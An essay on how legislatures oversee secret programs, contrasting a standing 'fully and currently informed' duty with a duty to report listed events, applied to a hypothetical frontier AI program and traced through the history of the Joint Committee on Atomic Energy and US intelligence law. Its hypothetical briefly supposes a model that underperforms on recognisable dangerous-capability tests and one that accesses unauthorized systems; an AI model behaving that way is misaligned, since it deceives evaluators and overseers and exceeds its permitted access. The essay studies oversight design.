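# Keeping a legislature "fully and currently informed" versus reporting listed events: which duty reveals more of a secret frontier AI program

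## What is the difference between keeping a committee informed and reporting listed events?

Legislatures that fund secret government programs usually oversee them through a small committee whose members are allowed to know the secrets. The law can require a program to report to that committee in two ways. Under a standing duty, the program must keep the committee continuously informed about a whole field of activity. Under a listed-event duty, it must notify the committee when one of several specified events (the triggers) occurs, usually by a deadline.

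In the United States, a standing duty typically requires officials to keep a committee "fully and currently informed". *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence* (Cumming, 2006), a memorandum from Congress's research staff, traces the phrase to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Congress later applied it to the intelligence agencies. According to the legislative history that Cumming reviewed, officials must give complete and timely notice, in as much detail as the committees require, without waiting for a request.

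The choice between the two duties would matter a great deal for a secret frontier AI program, meaning one that trains or runs the most capable AI models of its time. There is no public evidence that the United States government has such a program, but a hypothetical one can show how the duties differ.

### Two clauses for one program

Suppose that a Director runs the program and that one committee oversees it. The standing duty takes a single sentence:

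> The Director shall keep the Committee fully and currently informed of all activities of the Program, including significant activities that the Program plans and significant failures.

The listed-event duty has to spell out its triggers:

> The Director shall notify the Committee in writing within 48 hours after:
> (a) the Program begins a training run of more than 10^27 operations;
> (b) a model gains access to a computer system that the Program has not authorized it to use; or
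> (c) the Program gives another agency a model for use in operations.

A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data. Engineers measure its size by counting arithmetic operations, and 10^27 operations is only an illustrative figure.

Suppose the program starts a run of 2 × 10^27 operations on a Monday. Under the duty to report listed events, the Director has almost nothing to decide, because the run exceeds the reporting threshold and a notice must reach the committee by Wednesday. Under the duty to keep the committee informed, the Director has to judge whether the committee already knows enough. If a briefing last month mentioned that a larger run was coming, the Director may honestly conclude that it does.

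On Thursday the testers report that the model does worse on tests for dangerous skills whenever the test is easy to recognise as a test, which suggests that earlier results understated its abilities. None of the three triggers fits, so the list does not require the Director to tell the committee. Under the standing duty, the Director must decide whether the committee is still "fully" informed without this result. A conscientious Director would conclude that it is not, but a busy one might call the result preliminary and wait for more data.

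### Who judges, by when, and with what proof

Under a standing duty to keep a committee informed, the program itself judges what is reportable. For US intelligence agencies, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive *Congressional Notification* leaves that decision to the head of each agency. The directive leans towards disclosure, since agencies in doubt should notify and its long list of examples is "not exhaustive". But under it, some activities do not warrant written notice, and the agency head may consider what the committees have already heard.

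Under a duty to report listed events, the legislature makes most of the decisions about what must be reported when it writes the list. The official still has to decide whether an event fits the list, which is a narrower question but can be disputed. For example, whether the program "authorized" a model's access to a system may depend on how a lawyer reads a network policy.

The duties also fall due at different times. "Currently" sets no date, and although the intelligence directive adds a 14-day deadline, the 14 days start only when the agency head makes a final determination that the committees should hear of the matter. Until then, there is no deadline. The 48 hours in the model list run from the event, and Congress has used the same period in statutes. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) that the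 Secretary of Defense must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, such as a raid to kill or capture a particular person.

Such a notice is fast, but it arrives after the operation. The standing duty on the intelligence agencies extends to significant activities they anticipate, so the committees should hear of those beforehand. A drafter can get the same effect from a list by setting an early trigger, such as ten days before a training run begins, but this works only for planned events. For an accident, the drafter must decide whether the reporting period starts when the model breaks into another system or when somebody notices, perhaps three weeks later.

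If the committee hears nothing for six months under the listed-event duty, it can conclude only that none of the three events occurred, assuming the Director obeyed the law. It can easily mistake a quiet half-year for a safe one. Under the standing duty, the same silence would be a warning, because a working program always has activities to report. Partial silence is harder to interpret. If monthly briefings never mention trouble in testing, the committee cannot tell whether there was no trouble or whether the Director thought it too minor to raise.

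Some legislatures might want to require a nothing-to-report certificate, a signed periodic statement that no reportable event has occurred. An official who fails to send a notice can say the omission was accidental, but that excuse is much weaker for someone who signed a false certificate. The certificate suits a list of events better than a standing duty to keep the committee informed, because a Director can check three triggers against the program's records before signing, but whether the committee is "fully informed" is a matter of opinion.

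A breach of the listed-event duty is also easier to prove. The committee must show when the event happened and that it received no notice. To prove a breach of the standing duty, it must also argue that the matter was significant and that nothing it had already been told covered it. The Director may reply that a slide in the March briefing mentioned "evaluation anomalies". The wording of a real standing duty can offer a further defence. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, agency heads must inform the committees only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for the protection of especially sensitive secrets. Good records narrow these disputes, and the intelligence directive requires agencies to follow any oral notification with a written one that names the members and staff who heard it. Under either duty, though, the committee first has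 to discover that the event took place, and the evidence for that is inside the program.

An event that nobody foresaw falls outside the list, however grave it is. The legislature can add a fourth trigger, but only after it has learned of the event in some other way. The standing duty covers the event from the start because it covers everything the program does. But the duty has no effect until someone in the program notices the event, sees that it matters and tells the Director.

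A legislature can combine the two forms in a hybrid duty, which is a standing duty that also names events the program must always report. The intelligence agencies' directive comes close to this. Alongside its general presumption of notice, it requires an agency's chief lawyer to tell the committees of any significant new legal interpretation within 30 days after the agency starts an activity that relies on it.

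### Why secrecy makes the committee depend on the program

A committee that oversees an open program rarely relies on the program's own reports alone. Journalists talk to contractors, people harmed by the program obtain documents through lawsuits, and a rival agency competing for the same budget has reason to point out failures. Secrecy closes most of these channels. Sources may not risk talking to journalists, people who were harmed may not know that anything happened, and officials at the rival agency have no access. Even the rest of the legislature may lack information. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the US atomic program from 1946 to 1977, had access to restricted data that other committees did not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*.

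Leaks have mattered. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress became interested in regular notice of secret intelligence activities because of press disclosures in the 1970s. But those disclosures exposed abuses that had already taken place, during years of limited oversight. A leak also depends on someone being willing to risk prosecution, so a committee cannot rely on one.

The intelligence agencies must also hand over material that their committees request, under the same section of the U.S. Code that contains the standing duty. But a committee must know roughly what to request. In the imaginary program, a member who had never heard that the model performs differently on recognisable tests would have no reason to ask for the testers' report. So what the committee knows depends largely on the wording of the reporting duty and the willingness of officials to follow it.

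### When an event counts as caught

A reporting duty catches an event when the responsible committee learns of it from the program, in time to act and in terms it can understand. If the committee learns of a model's break-in from a newspaper, the duty did not catch it. If it hears about a dangerous training run after the run has ended, it can no longer ask for a delay. If the notice consists of a benchmark name and a score, members without technical staff may not understand what it means.

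Congress can act on what it is told even though it has no statutory power to veto a covert action, a government activity meant to influence conditions abroad while the US role stays unacknowledged. Its members can still object in private and try to cut off money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains. An event is reported in time if Congress learns of it while those steps could still change something.

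Events can escape the committee in four ways.

Sometimes no duty covers the event. A training run of 9 × 10^26 operations is below the threshold in the model list, so the Director may lawfully keep quiet about it. A broad duty can have the same gap if officials can relabel an activity. A 2009 House report, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, criticized the Defense Department for too readily classifying secret intelligence-gathering as preparation for a distant military operation. Activities with that label often escaped oversight by the intelligence committees, and the report described the defense committees as unlikely to oversee work outside their jurisdiction.

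Staff may also fail to recognise that an event is reportable. The testers might mistake the odd scores for a software fault and try to fix it. To guard against this, the intelligence directive requires each agency to train its staff every year in their obligations to the committees, and to appoint a senior official with access to all relevant information to identify reportable matters.

In other cases officials recognise the event and withhold it. They may fear a leak, embarrassment or the loss of their funding, and they may have a lawyer's opinion that the law permits silence. The committee cannot tell deliberate withholding from an honest failure to recognise an event, because it receives nothing in either case. Training helps officials recognise events but does not stop deliberate withholding, for which a legislature would need penalties or some independent source of information.

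Finally, the program may tell the committee too late or too vaguely for the information to be useful. The Director could report the odd test results in one line of a long presentation, or mention them aloud to one member at the end of a meeting, and the program would have complied on paper. Whether the committee could act on the information depends a good deal on how it receives secrets.

### Who hears a classified briefing

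A classified briefing is a closed meeting at which officials present secret information to people with permission to hear it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's workspaces were windowless and lead-lined, the Capitol Police guarded them, and most hearings were closed, according to its *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence Activities* (2007).

Each chamber and committee sets its own rules on attendance, which the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) describes. House members must swear an oath of secrecy before they receive classified information, but senators take no such oath. Staff generally need a security clearance and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. A House member's own office may have at most two cleared aides, who may not hold clearances for Sensitive Compartmented Information, the category that protects intelligence sources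 and methods. For a program at that level of secrecy, a representative therefore has to rely on the committee's staff to explain what the officials said. A representative from outside the House intelligence committee needs the consent of its chair, who consults the senior member of the minority party. The committee may refuse access, offer only a briefing, or open some or all of its files, and it decides whether the visitor may take notes or bring a cleared aide.

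The executive branch sometimes briefs only a few congressional leaders. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may limit notice of a covert action to the Gang of Eight: the party leaders of both chambers and the chairs and ranking minority members of the two intelligence committees. For other very sensitive intelligence activities, the executive branch sometimes briefs only those chairs and ranking members, known as the Four Corners. This practice rests on custom and has no basis in statute.

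Notifying a full committee differs in practice from notifying only its leaders. When Cumming reviewed the intelligence committees' rules in 2006, every member had a right to see all the papers the committee received. A written notice to the committee was therefore available to all of them, while an oral notice to the chair left no document for them to see. Some members whom the executive branch had briefed on a National Security Agency surveillance program told reporters and the President that they could not discuss it even with colleagues on the intelligence committees. Critics of such restricted briefings also object that participants cannot take notes or consult their lawyers. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders answer that the practice protects operations while still involving Congress, and that leaders who object can take their concerns to the President or use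 the budget.

By the definition above, an event that only the leaders have heard about is not yet caught, because the committee has not learned of it. Since 2010 the law has required the President, within 180 days, either to give all members of the intelligence committees access to the covert action decision or to explain why access must stay restricted. If a legislature copied that rule for an AI program, a three-month training run could finish before most of the committee knew it had begun.

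## How well did the 1946 duty keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy informed?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 placed the first "fully and currently informed" duty on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the five-member civilian agency that took over the wartime bomb program in January 1947. During the war, the program had escaped general scrutiny by Congress. Officials hid its funding requests in the budgets of several agencies, and four committee chairmen reviewed them. According to the Congressional Research Service, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who published a study of the Joint Committee in 1961, thought the success of this arrangement may have influenced the drafters of the Act. The Act replaced the four chairmen with a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives that had a legal right to be kept informed.

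The committee lasted thirty years, and the sentence entitling it to the Commission's information changed little in that time. What the committee learned varied considerably between periods, which makes it possible to judge how much the sentence achieved on its own.

### One sentence and the powers around it

Section 15(b) of the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about all its activities. Unlike current intelligence law, the section made no exception for especially sensitive secrets, but in practice it left the Commission to judge whether the committee knew enough.

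Section 15 set no penalty for failing to keep the committee informed. A witness who defied a committee subpoena could be prosecuted, because the section applied the general statutes on uncooperative witnesses. The Act made it a crime to wilfully violate any of its provisions, but its definition of "person" excluded the Commission and its officers when they were exercising their authorized functions. The criminal clause therefore probably could not have been used against a commissioner who kept quiet.

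The same Act created a similar duty with a way to settle disputes. Section 2 set up a Military Liaison Committee of Army and Navy representatives, which the Commission had to keep "fully informed" about military matters. If the liaison committee objected to something the Commission had done, planned or failed to do, it could take the objection to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, either of whom could refer it to the President for a final decision. The Joint Committee had no such procedure, so a member who suspected that the Commission was withholding information had to rely on the Joint Committee's other powers.

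The Joint Committee had considerable powers and resources. Both chambers had to send it every bill that primarily concerned atomic energy. Section 15(e) let it hire as many experts as it thought necessary and use the "services, information, facilities, and personnel" of government departments, including the agency it oversaw. Most standing committees could then employ four professional and six clerical staff, according to the Congressional Research Service, while the Joint Committee averaged about twenty people. The committee's senators also held the Senate confirmation hearings for the agency's commissioners and general manager.

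Most agencies had to explain their programs to a specialist committee each year before they could ask for money. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the AEC's early years, the 1946 Act exempted the Commission from this step because its work was so secret. The Act authorized "such sums as may be necessary", with no end date, and the Commission took its requests straight to the appropriations committees. The Joint Committee was therefore entitled to hear everything, but it had no yearly review in which the Commission had to account for itself.

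### 1947 to 1949: the chairman who did not know the size of the stockpile

Green and Rosenthal described the committee as relatively passive in its first three years. The clearest evidence is a speech that Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, who had sponsored the 1946 Act and had just become the committee's chairman, gave in Detroit on January 31, 1949. The text, *Address by Senator Brien McMahon before the Economic Club of Detroit* (1949), survived in his FBI file, and a researcher later obtained it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) recounts.

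McMahon had belonged to the committee since it began, but he did not know how many atomic bombs the country had or how fast the Commission was making new ones. He asked, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" He said the commissioners, high-ranking military men and a few others knew. The country had by then put more than three billion dollars into atomic weapons. McMahon argued that Congress needed the figure to sensibly debate a large aircraft carrier, the size of the air force or the level of taxes. A big stockpile might make some of the spending unnecessary, and a small one might call for more.

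McMahon did not accuse the Commission of refusing to tell him the numbers. He said the committee was "indisputably" entitled to them, but he gave reasons why its members might not want them. He asked what use the figure would be to Congress if the members who learned it could not repeat it. He doubted that Senator Homer Ferguson of Michigan, who was not on the committee, could properly vote on taxes or armaments on the word of his colleague Arthur Vandenberg, who was. He also argued that each additional person who knew the number made a leak more likely, although the committee had not leaked so far. He ended the speech without settling whether the eighteen members should even ask to be told.

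An FBI memorandum filed with the speech records a more practical motive for raising the subject. McMahon had told an FBI official that the Army and Navy were both asking for billions, that he feared the money was being wasted, and that as a senator he would have to account for it.

The number of bombs was probably the most important fact about the program, and the committee did not have it for at least two years. By the definition used earlier, the duty did not catch it. Yet it is hard to call this a plain breach. A standing duty is supposed to make officials report without being asked, so that the committee need not know what to ask for. Here the members knew what to ask for but chose not to, and the Commission did not insist on telling them. Section 15(b) did not prevent this arrangement, and neither side had any reason to complain about it.

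The committee learned a lot about subjects that interested it. Under Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, the Iowa Republican who chaired it in 1947 and 1948, it concentrated on security. Two former intelligence officers directed its staff of fourteen. Its first report to Congress, in January 1948, dealt with guards, visitors, documents and above all the loyalty of employees. Hickenlooper called a special meeting in November 1947 to find out whether the AEC had cleared anyone it should not have, and the AEC's security director admitted that some of the decisions would be hard to defend. That was an embarrassing admission to make to an overseer, so the duty seems to have worked on this subject. In April 1948 David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, also went to Hickenlooper's office to report on a weapon test called Sandstone, though only Hickenlooper heard the report, at least on that occasion.

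The same spring showed how easily a President could cut off information to the committee. The House Un-American Activities Committee, hunting for communists in government, had demanded the FBI's report on the physicist Edward Condon. President Truman responded on March 13, 1948 by forbidding anyone in the executive branch outside his own office to release personnel records. The order also ended the Joint Committee's access to the files of AEC employees. The Commission had opposed this. "We got a bloody nose trying to get this exception," one commissioner, Sumner Pike, told the committee. Hickenlooper telephoned Truman on April 8 to ask for a change, and Truman refused. But that morning Lilienthal and his general counsel had worked out a procedure with the Attorney General for showing the committee the files, and Truman accepted it later that day.

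The committee's access had lapsed for nearly four weeks while section 15(b) was fully in force. In Hewlett and Duncan's account, access returned because Lilienthal wanted to keep what they call the "special relationship" with the committee, not because of the statute. Their official history may flatter the agency, but the sequence of dates does not depend on anyone's motives.

Other committees fared worse. In 1947 the AEC asked a House appropriations subcommittee for $250 million in cash. By agreement with John Taber, the chairman of the Appropriations Committee, it first presented only unclassified data. The subcommittee found these inadequate, so the Commission returned with classified information. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Wigglesworth, considered this no more helpful and recommended cutting the request by $75 million. Taber hoped that the Commission would return with "some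 figures that some committee or somebody in Congress can understand". Hewlett and Duncan partly excuse the Commission because it had inherited poor accounts from the Army, but the subcommittee still could not use the classified information it was given.

When the AEC's managers explained their next budget to the Joint Committee in May 1948, the members raised only one strong objection, to a request for help in lifting a limit on salaries. Hickenlooper dismissed the request as a matter for the appropriations committee. Lilienthal answered that the Commission would be in an impossible position if it could not look to the Joint Committee for support. Oddly, this was roughly the situation in the committee's second year, with the agency urging its overseer to take more responsibility.

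Confirming commissioners gave the committee leverage that it did not fully use to get information. The first commissioners' terms were due to end in August 1948, and Truman nominated Lilienthal for another five years. Hickenlooper doubted the abilities of most of the commissioners, and some Republican senators did not want to confirm anyone for a term that would outlast Truman's. Hickenlooper steered through a bill, which Truman signed, extending all five terms to June 1950. The dispute was about Lilienthal's politics and management, and nobody appears to have made fuller reporting a condition of the extension.

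### What changed in late 1949

In the summer of 1949 Hickenlooper, now in the minority, investigated the Commission on his own charges of mismanagement. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August, and Hewlett and Duncan relate that by autumn pressure was building for a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. Green and Rosenthal date the committee's transformation to these months, when it took on a role of "vigorous leadership" and pushed a "willing but cautious" Commission to expand its programs.

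Congress had not changed the duty since January 1949, when McMahon was still ignorant of the stockpile, but the committee now wanted to take part in decisions before the Commission made them. The Congressional Research Service attributes much of the committee's power to personalities and circumstances, and says that Congress had not set out to create one of the most powerful committees in its history. It also attributes the committee's influence to its insistence on getting information while matters were still pending. That insistence came from the members. Section 15(b) gave them a good legal argument for it, but that argument had been available since 1946.

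The sentence may deserve more credit. A 1975 Congressional Research Service memorandum by Herbert Jasper pointed out that the duty was part of a statute, whereas Congress usually creates its committees by resolution. The executive branch might have ignored the same words in a resolution, which would not have had the force of law. This seems right, since a committee with no legal entitlement to information would have been in a weaker position against a President, and the AEC's lawyers would have had less reason to support it. But the entitlement explains only why the Commission had to answer the committee's questions, and the committee still had to decide to ask them.

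The committee also gradually acquired the power that the 1946 Act had withheld. From 1954 the Commission needed authorizing legislation for new construction and land purchases. Congress widened the requirement in 1957 and extended it to all AEC spending in 1963. The Joint Committee wrote the annual bills, and the Commission had to appear and explain its plans before it could have the money. The committee therefore no longer had to rely on asking awkward questions or waiting for the Commission to report unprompted. When the House and Senate disagreed on a bill, which was rare, Joint Committee members from each chamber settled the difference. An AEC official who did not keep the committee informed risked having the project left out of the final law.

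### Thirty days before the committee

In 1951 Congress supplemented the standing duty with a specific requirement. Before the AEC could exchange restricted atomic data with another country, the proposal had to lie before the Joint Committee for 30 days while Congress was in session. Members had already been uneasy about such exchanges. In July 1949 most of the committee reportedly opposed giving atomic information to any foreign country, including Britain, according to *U.K Canada And A-Bomb* (1949), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *Northern Advocate*.

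The 1951 rule added a listed-event duty with an early trigger to the AEC's standing duty, making it a hybrid. More triggers followed. By the time the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) published a pamphlet on its own work, the list included the following proposals.

| What the AEC or the President proposed | Days it had to wait, with Congress in session |
|---|---|
| An agreement with another country on civil uses of atomic energy | 30 |
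| An agreement to share military atomic information or materials with an ally (from 1958) | 60 |
| Adding a substance to the legally controlled nuclear materials | 30 |
| A long-term contract for electricity | 30 |
| A guaranteed price for plutonium produced by license holders | 45 |
| Terms for enriching nuclear material for license holders and foreign governments (from 1964) | 45 |
| A new arrangement in the program of demonstration power reactors, unless an authorization law had already approved it | 45 |

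On paper, the standing duty already covered all of this. A planned exchange with Britain was plainly one of "the Commission's activities", so a fully informed committee would have known of it. The list added waiting periods, and Green and Rosenthal thought their obvious purpose was to let the committee block what the executive branch planned. Congress could block the military agreements by passing a resolution of both chambers within the 60 days.

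The design was also largely self-enforcing. An agreement on civil uses could not take effect until the President had approved it in writing, the committee had received it and 30 days had passed. If an official forgot to send it or deliberately withheld it, the agreement had no legal force. Under section 15(b), by contrast, the Commission could leave an activity out of a briefing and continue it as before. Self-enforcement is a large advantage for a committee that has trouble proving what it was not told, because it works even if the committee has not discovered the omission.

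However, a waiting period works only for actions that need a legal document. Every item in the table is a contract, an agreement, a price or a formal determination, which somebody had to draft and sign on a particular day. A reactor accident, a disappointing test or the growth of the stockpile involves no such document, so McMahon could not have learned from a waiting period how many bombs there were.

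The waiting period could also become a formality. For most items, the committee could waive all or part of the 30 days by written resolution, and its pamphlet reports that it had done so many times to speed matters up. The committee usually held a hearing promptly after a submission, and a waiver after a hearing left members no less informed, since they had already read the proposal. But it did let the committee shorten the wait for a program it liked.

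The committee often got its way without formally objecting, because the Commission preferred to settle differences beforehand. In 1983, after the Joint Committee had ceased to exist, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overturn executive actions by a resolution that the President had no chance to veto. A rule that only requires an agency to notify a committee and wait does not need such a resolution, but without one, a committee that wanted to stop the agency would have to persuade it or get Congress to pass a law during the waiting period.

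### Strauss and the President's confidences

In 1954 Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act and extended the standing duty, which already required the AEC to keep the Joint Committee informed of everything it did. The Department of Defense now had to keep the committee fully and currently informed about the development, use or application of atomic energy within the department. Every other government agency, including the State Department and the Central Intelligence Agency, had to supply any information on atomic energy that the committee requested, but did not have to volunteer it. The committee's pamphlet mentions briefings from both State and the CIA.

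The extended duty came into force under Lewis Strauss, who became AEC chairman in 1953 and did not accept that the committee was entitled to everything. He was also President Eisenhower's adviser on atomic energy, and he withheld certain information from the committee, arguing that sharing it would prevent him from giving the President confidential advice.

The chairman's two positions made the claim difficult to answer from the text. Section 15(b) covered the activities of the Commission, and even its broad wording did not settle whether the chairman's advice to the President was one of those activities or private counsel from an adviser who also ran the Commission. A President can create this difficulty in any program by giving its director a second job in the White House. The narrower the duty's wording, the more information the director can treat as belonging to the White House job.

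Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico led the opposition. He and Strauss had been on poor terms since 1953, when Strauss opposed a plan for the government's Tennessee Valley Authority to sell electricity to AEC plants and declined to defend the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer against charges of disloyalty. Richard Baker, the Senate's historian, thought these disputes mattered less than Anderson's conviction that Congress must take part in the work of executive agencies, which made withholding information an affront to him in principle. Strauss may have been defending more than his conversations with Eisenhower. Green and Rosenthal describe the committee of 1955 to 1958 as a "policy-forging institution" whose influence the executive branch considered unwarranted. The two sides were fighting over who would run atomic policy, and control of information was part of that fight.

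Green and Rosenthal elsewhere described the committee and the AEC as so intertwined that executive privilege, the President's claim to keep internal advice from Congress, had become "almost meaningless" between them. The Strauss years are a serious exception. The close relationship seems to have depended on an AEC chairman who wanted it, and when the chairman did not, the committee went without the information despite the statute.

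Nobody took the question to court. The duty to inform had not gotten the committee what it wanted, but the power to confirm did once there was a vacancy. Strauss turned down Eisenhower's offer of another term in 1958, and the committee's senators agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after he gave assurances in public and closed hearings that he shared the committee's view of how to run the AEC. He kept to them, sometimes to the point of opposing Eisenhower's budget policy. Relations were calm for the next few years.

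The committee could still lose a dispute with the AEC. In 1973 a new AEC chairman, Dixie Lee Ray, reorganized the agency's staff without giving the committee the final say it expected. Some members and staff were annoyed, while others admired her firmness. Jasper observed in his memorandum that when both the commission and the committee were divided, a chairman with enough support among the commissioners could prevail.

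### What the rest of Congress knew

Most of the Joint Committee's information stayed within the committee. The 1954 Act allowed it to classify material it originated, which helped keep that material from other committees. Some overlap in membership reduced this isolation. By custom the Joint Committee always included members of the foreign relations and armed services committees, and after 1951 up to three of its senators joined the Senate Appropriations Committee when it considered atomic energy. The House Appropriations Committee refused a similar arrangement.

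Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri shows how little the overlap did to inform people outside the Joint Committee. He had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years and was a senior member of the Foreign Relations Committee, where he led a subcommittee that asked the military where it kept atomic weapons overseas. The military refused to tell him. He obtained a seat on the Joint Committee in 1971, reportedly for this reason. According to a *New York Times* report that the Congressional Research Service quotes, he learned only then how many atomic weapons the armed forces had, where they were and how the Pentagon bought them.

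The Joint Committee now knew much more than McMahon had in 1949. At some point after that, it had stopped being too cautious to receive the size of the arsenal. By 1974 Symington chaired its subcommittee on military applications. But the facts he had lacked were ones the Armed Services Committee needed for its ordinary work, and the Defense Department had a duty to volunteer atomic information only to the Joint Committee. McMahon had foreseen this problem when he asked how Ferguson was supposed to vote. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government did not officially reveal the current size of the arsenal to the public until May 2010.

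A standing duty to one committee can work well and leave the legislature as a whole no better informed. The Senate committee that reported the 1946 bill described the Joint Committee as a means of keeping Congress "fully acquainted at all times" with the AEC's work, but on weapons, at least, that did not happen. The Act required the AEC to report to Congress on its activities every January and July, yet in 1949, after two years of such reports, McMahon complained that Congress still had only the most general idea of what it had bought.

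### A committee that wanted the program to grow

Symington found the information he had come for, and was "admittedly shocked" by how the committee worked. It seemed to have no distance from the AEC or the Pentagon. He was particularly disturbed by the influence of Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who promoted the Navy's multibillion-dollar nuclear-powered ship and submarine projects. Craig Hosmer, a Republican member, had complained more mildly in 1960 that he sometimes could not tell which policy questions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC.

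Critics outside Congress accused the committee of promoting atomic energy. In 1976 Common Cause, a public advocacy group, published a study that called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Other activists said that it listened only to the nuclear lobby and had failed to deal with the spread of nuclear technology to other countries. This was the language of opponents arguing for the committee's abolition, but the committee's own account supports the charge that it was a promoter. Its 1974 pamphlet presented as achievements the projects it had "expedited and supported": nuclear propulsion for the Navy, the hydrogen bomb, a larger atomic power program, the irradiation of food, atomic energy in space and a new type of reactor. Green and Rosenthal, writing well before these critics, thought the committee's "positive sense of mission" was its essence and the main way it departed from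 congressional tradition.

The criticism is more about what the committee did with information than whether it received any, but the two are connected. The AEC was exceptionally open with the committee, probably in part because an agency has little to fear from telling its secrets to people who want it to succeed. In the early years the committee generally defended the AEC against other parts of Congress, and once kept the Senate in session until dawn to get a budget compromise the agency could accept. The relationship soured when their aims diverged, as they did under Strauss. Members who wanted more reactors and submarines also had less reason to look for evidence against them. The duty to inform obliges a program to supply what the committee has not thought to ask for, but someone on the committee still has to treat bad news as important.

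By the early 1970s some committee members had begun to worry about the safety of nuclear power, and the shared sense of purpose weakened. Groups concerned about safety also objected that the AEC both promoted and regulated the industry. In 1974 Congress replaced the AEC with one agency to regulate nuclear power and another for research and development. That year the House also gave another committee special oversight of civilian nuclear energy.

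### The same sentence without the committee

Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977 but kept the duty. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 95-110* (1977) requires the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep the House and Senate committees with jurisdiction over them "fully and currently informed" of their activities, and this duty still binds the Energy Department. The Departments of Defense and State owe the same duty to the committees that handle the national security side of nuclear energy, on matters within those committees' jurisdiction. Other agencies must answer the committees' requests. The law also divided the Joint Committee's files among its successors and gave copies to committees that shared a subject.

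Some of the surrounding powers survived in reduced form. Committees may still borrow staff from the agencies, but they must reimburse the agencies and get prior written consent from the committee that manages their chamber's internal affairs. No committee kept the exclusive claim on every atomic energy bill, since jurisdiction now depended on the ordinary rules of the House and Senate. There was also no longer a single group of members who could question the agency, write its annual spending law and settle the final text between the two chambers.

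The transfer of the duty to several committees is about as close as the history comes to a test of the wording by itself. The test is imperfect because the AEC no longer existed, nuclear power had become an open and contested industry, and spreading the duty across committees ended the isolation that had frustrated Symington. But if the wording had produced the Joint Committee's access, the committees that inherited the duty should have had similar access. In 2004 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Joint Committee had demanded information from the executive branch in a fashion that "arguably has no equivalent today".

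## What does "fully and currently informed" require in US intelligence law?

In May 1976, a year before Congress abolished the Joint Committee, the Senate used that committee's "fully and currently informed" wording to describe what the intelligence agencies should tell its new intelligence committee. Congress already had a reporting rule that covered only one kind of event, covert action. The present law grew out of both.

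### From one trigger to a standing duty

The older rule, the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974, covered CIA operations abroad other than those meant solely to obtain intelligence. The CIA could not spend money on such an operation unless the President found it important to national security and reported its "description and scope" to the appropriate committees "in a timely fashion". Each covert operation triggered the duty to report, and the penalty for not reporting was, on paper, the loss of funding.

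The amendment covered little else. Its text, reprinted in *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980), the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the bill that replaced it, left out intelligence failures and covert operations by agencies other than the CIA. It also did not apply during a declared war or military operations under the War Powers Resolution. When it did apply, the CIA had to report its most sensitive plans to seven or eight committees (the committee's report gives both figures). Reports had to be "timely", but the amendment set no deadline. In 1980, while Hughes-Ryan was still in force, President Carter sent a force to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the intelligence committees beforehand. The Director of Central Intelligence, Stansfield Turner, briefed them afterwards, and most members reportedly accepted the need for secrecy, according to the Congressional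 Research Service.

Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate committee in 1976, took the opposite approach. Under it, the agencies should keep the committee "fully and currently informed", give it what it requested and tell it of significant activities in advance. Herbert Jasper had warned a year earlier that the executive branch might ignore such words in a mere resolution. By the committee's own account that did not happen, since in its first four years it never needed a subpoena to get information from the executive branch. But the committee was praising an arrangement it wanted to make law, and it could not have known about anything the agencies had kept from it.

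The 1980 Act put the Senate's wording into statute. The bill began as a complete charter for the intelligence agencies, but in May the committee cut it back to the reporting provisions. The Act removed the reporting clause from Hughes-Ryan but kept the rule that the President must approve each covert CIA operation. It also declared each of these operations a "significant anticipated intelligence activity", and agencies had to report it only to the two intelligence committees. Covert operations thus became one part of a duty to report on "all intelligence activities".

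The committee explained the phrase by pointing to the Joint Committee, which it believed had received complete and timely notice for over thirty years. That overstated how well the 1946 sentence had worked, given how little Senator McMahon knew in 1949. The committee added that an agency head must keep it informed of "all major policies, directives, and intelligence activities". It is unclear whether "major" applies only to the policies or also to the activities. Cumming took his definition of the phrase from this report, and neither text explains how a committee could tell that it was fully informed.

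### What the President owes

After the Iran-Contra affair, Congress repealed what remained of Hughes-Ryan in 1991 and wrote three new sections, now numbered 3091 to 3093 in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Section 3091 begins by requiring the President to "ensure" that the intelligence committees are kept fully and currently informed. Until then, only the Director of Central Intelligence and the agency heads owed this duty. The Senate Intelligence Committee wanted the President to owe it too, because he controls every agency and may have "unique knowledge" of secret activities. Under the older wording, an operation known only to the White House might have had no agency head to report it.

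Congress left "intelligence activities" largely undefined. It specified only that the term includes covert actions and financial intelligence activities, so it is uncertain whether work on an AI model would qualify.

The President does not need the committees' approval before starting an intelligence activity. Senator Howard Baker asked for that assurance during the 1976 debate, and Congress has kept it since. Even so, Turner testified in 1980 that the committees' reviews had influenced how the CIA carried out covert actions, and that the influence had been "absolutely" beneficial.

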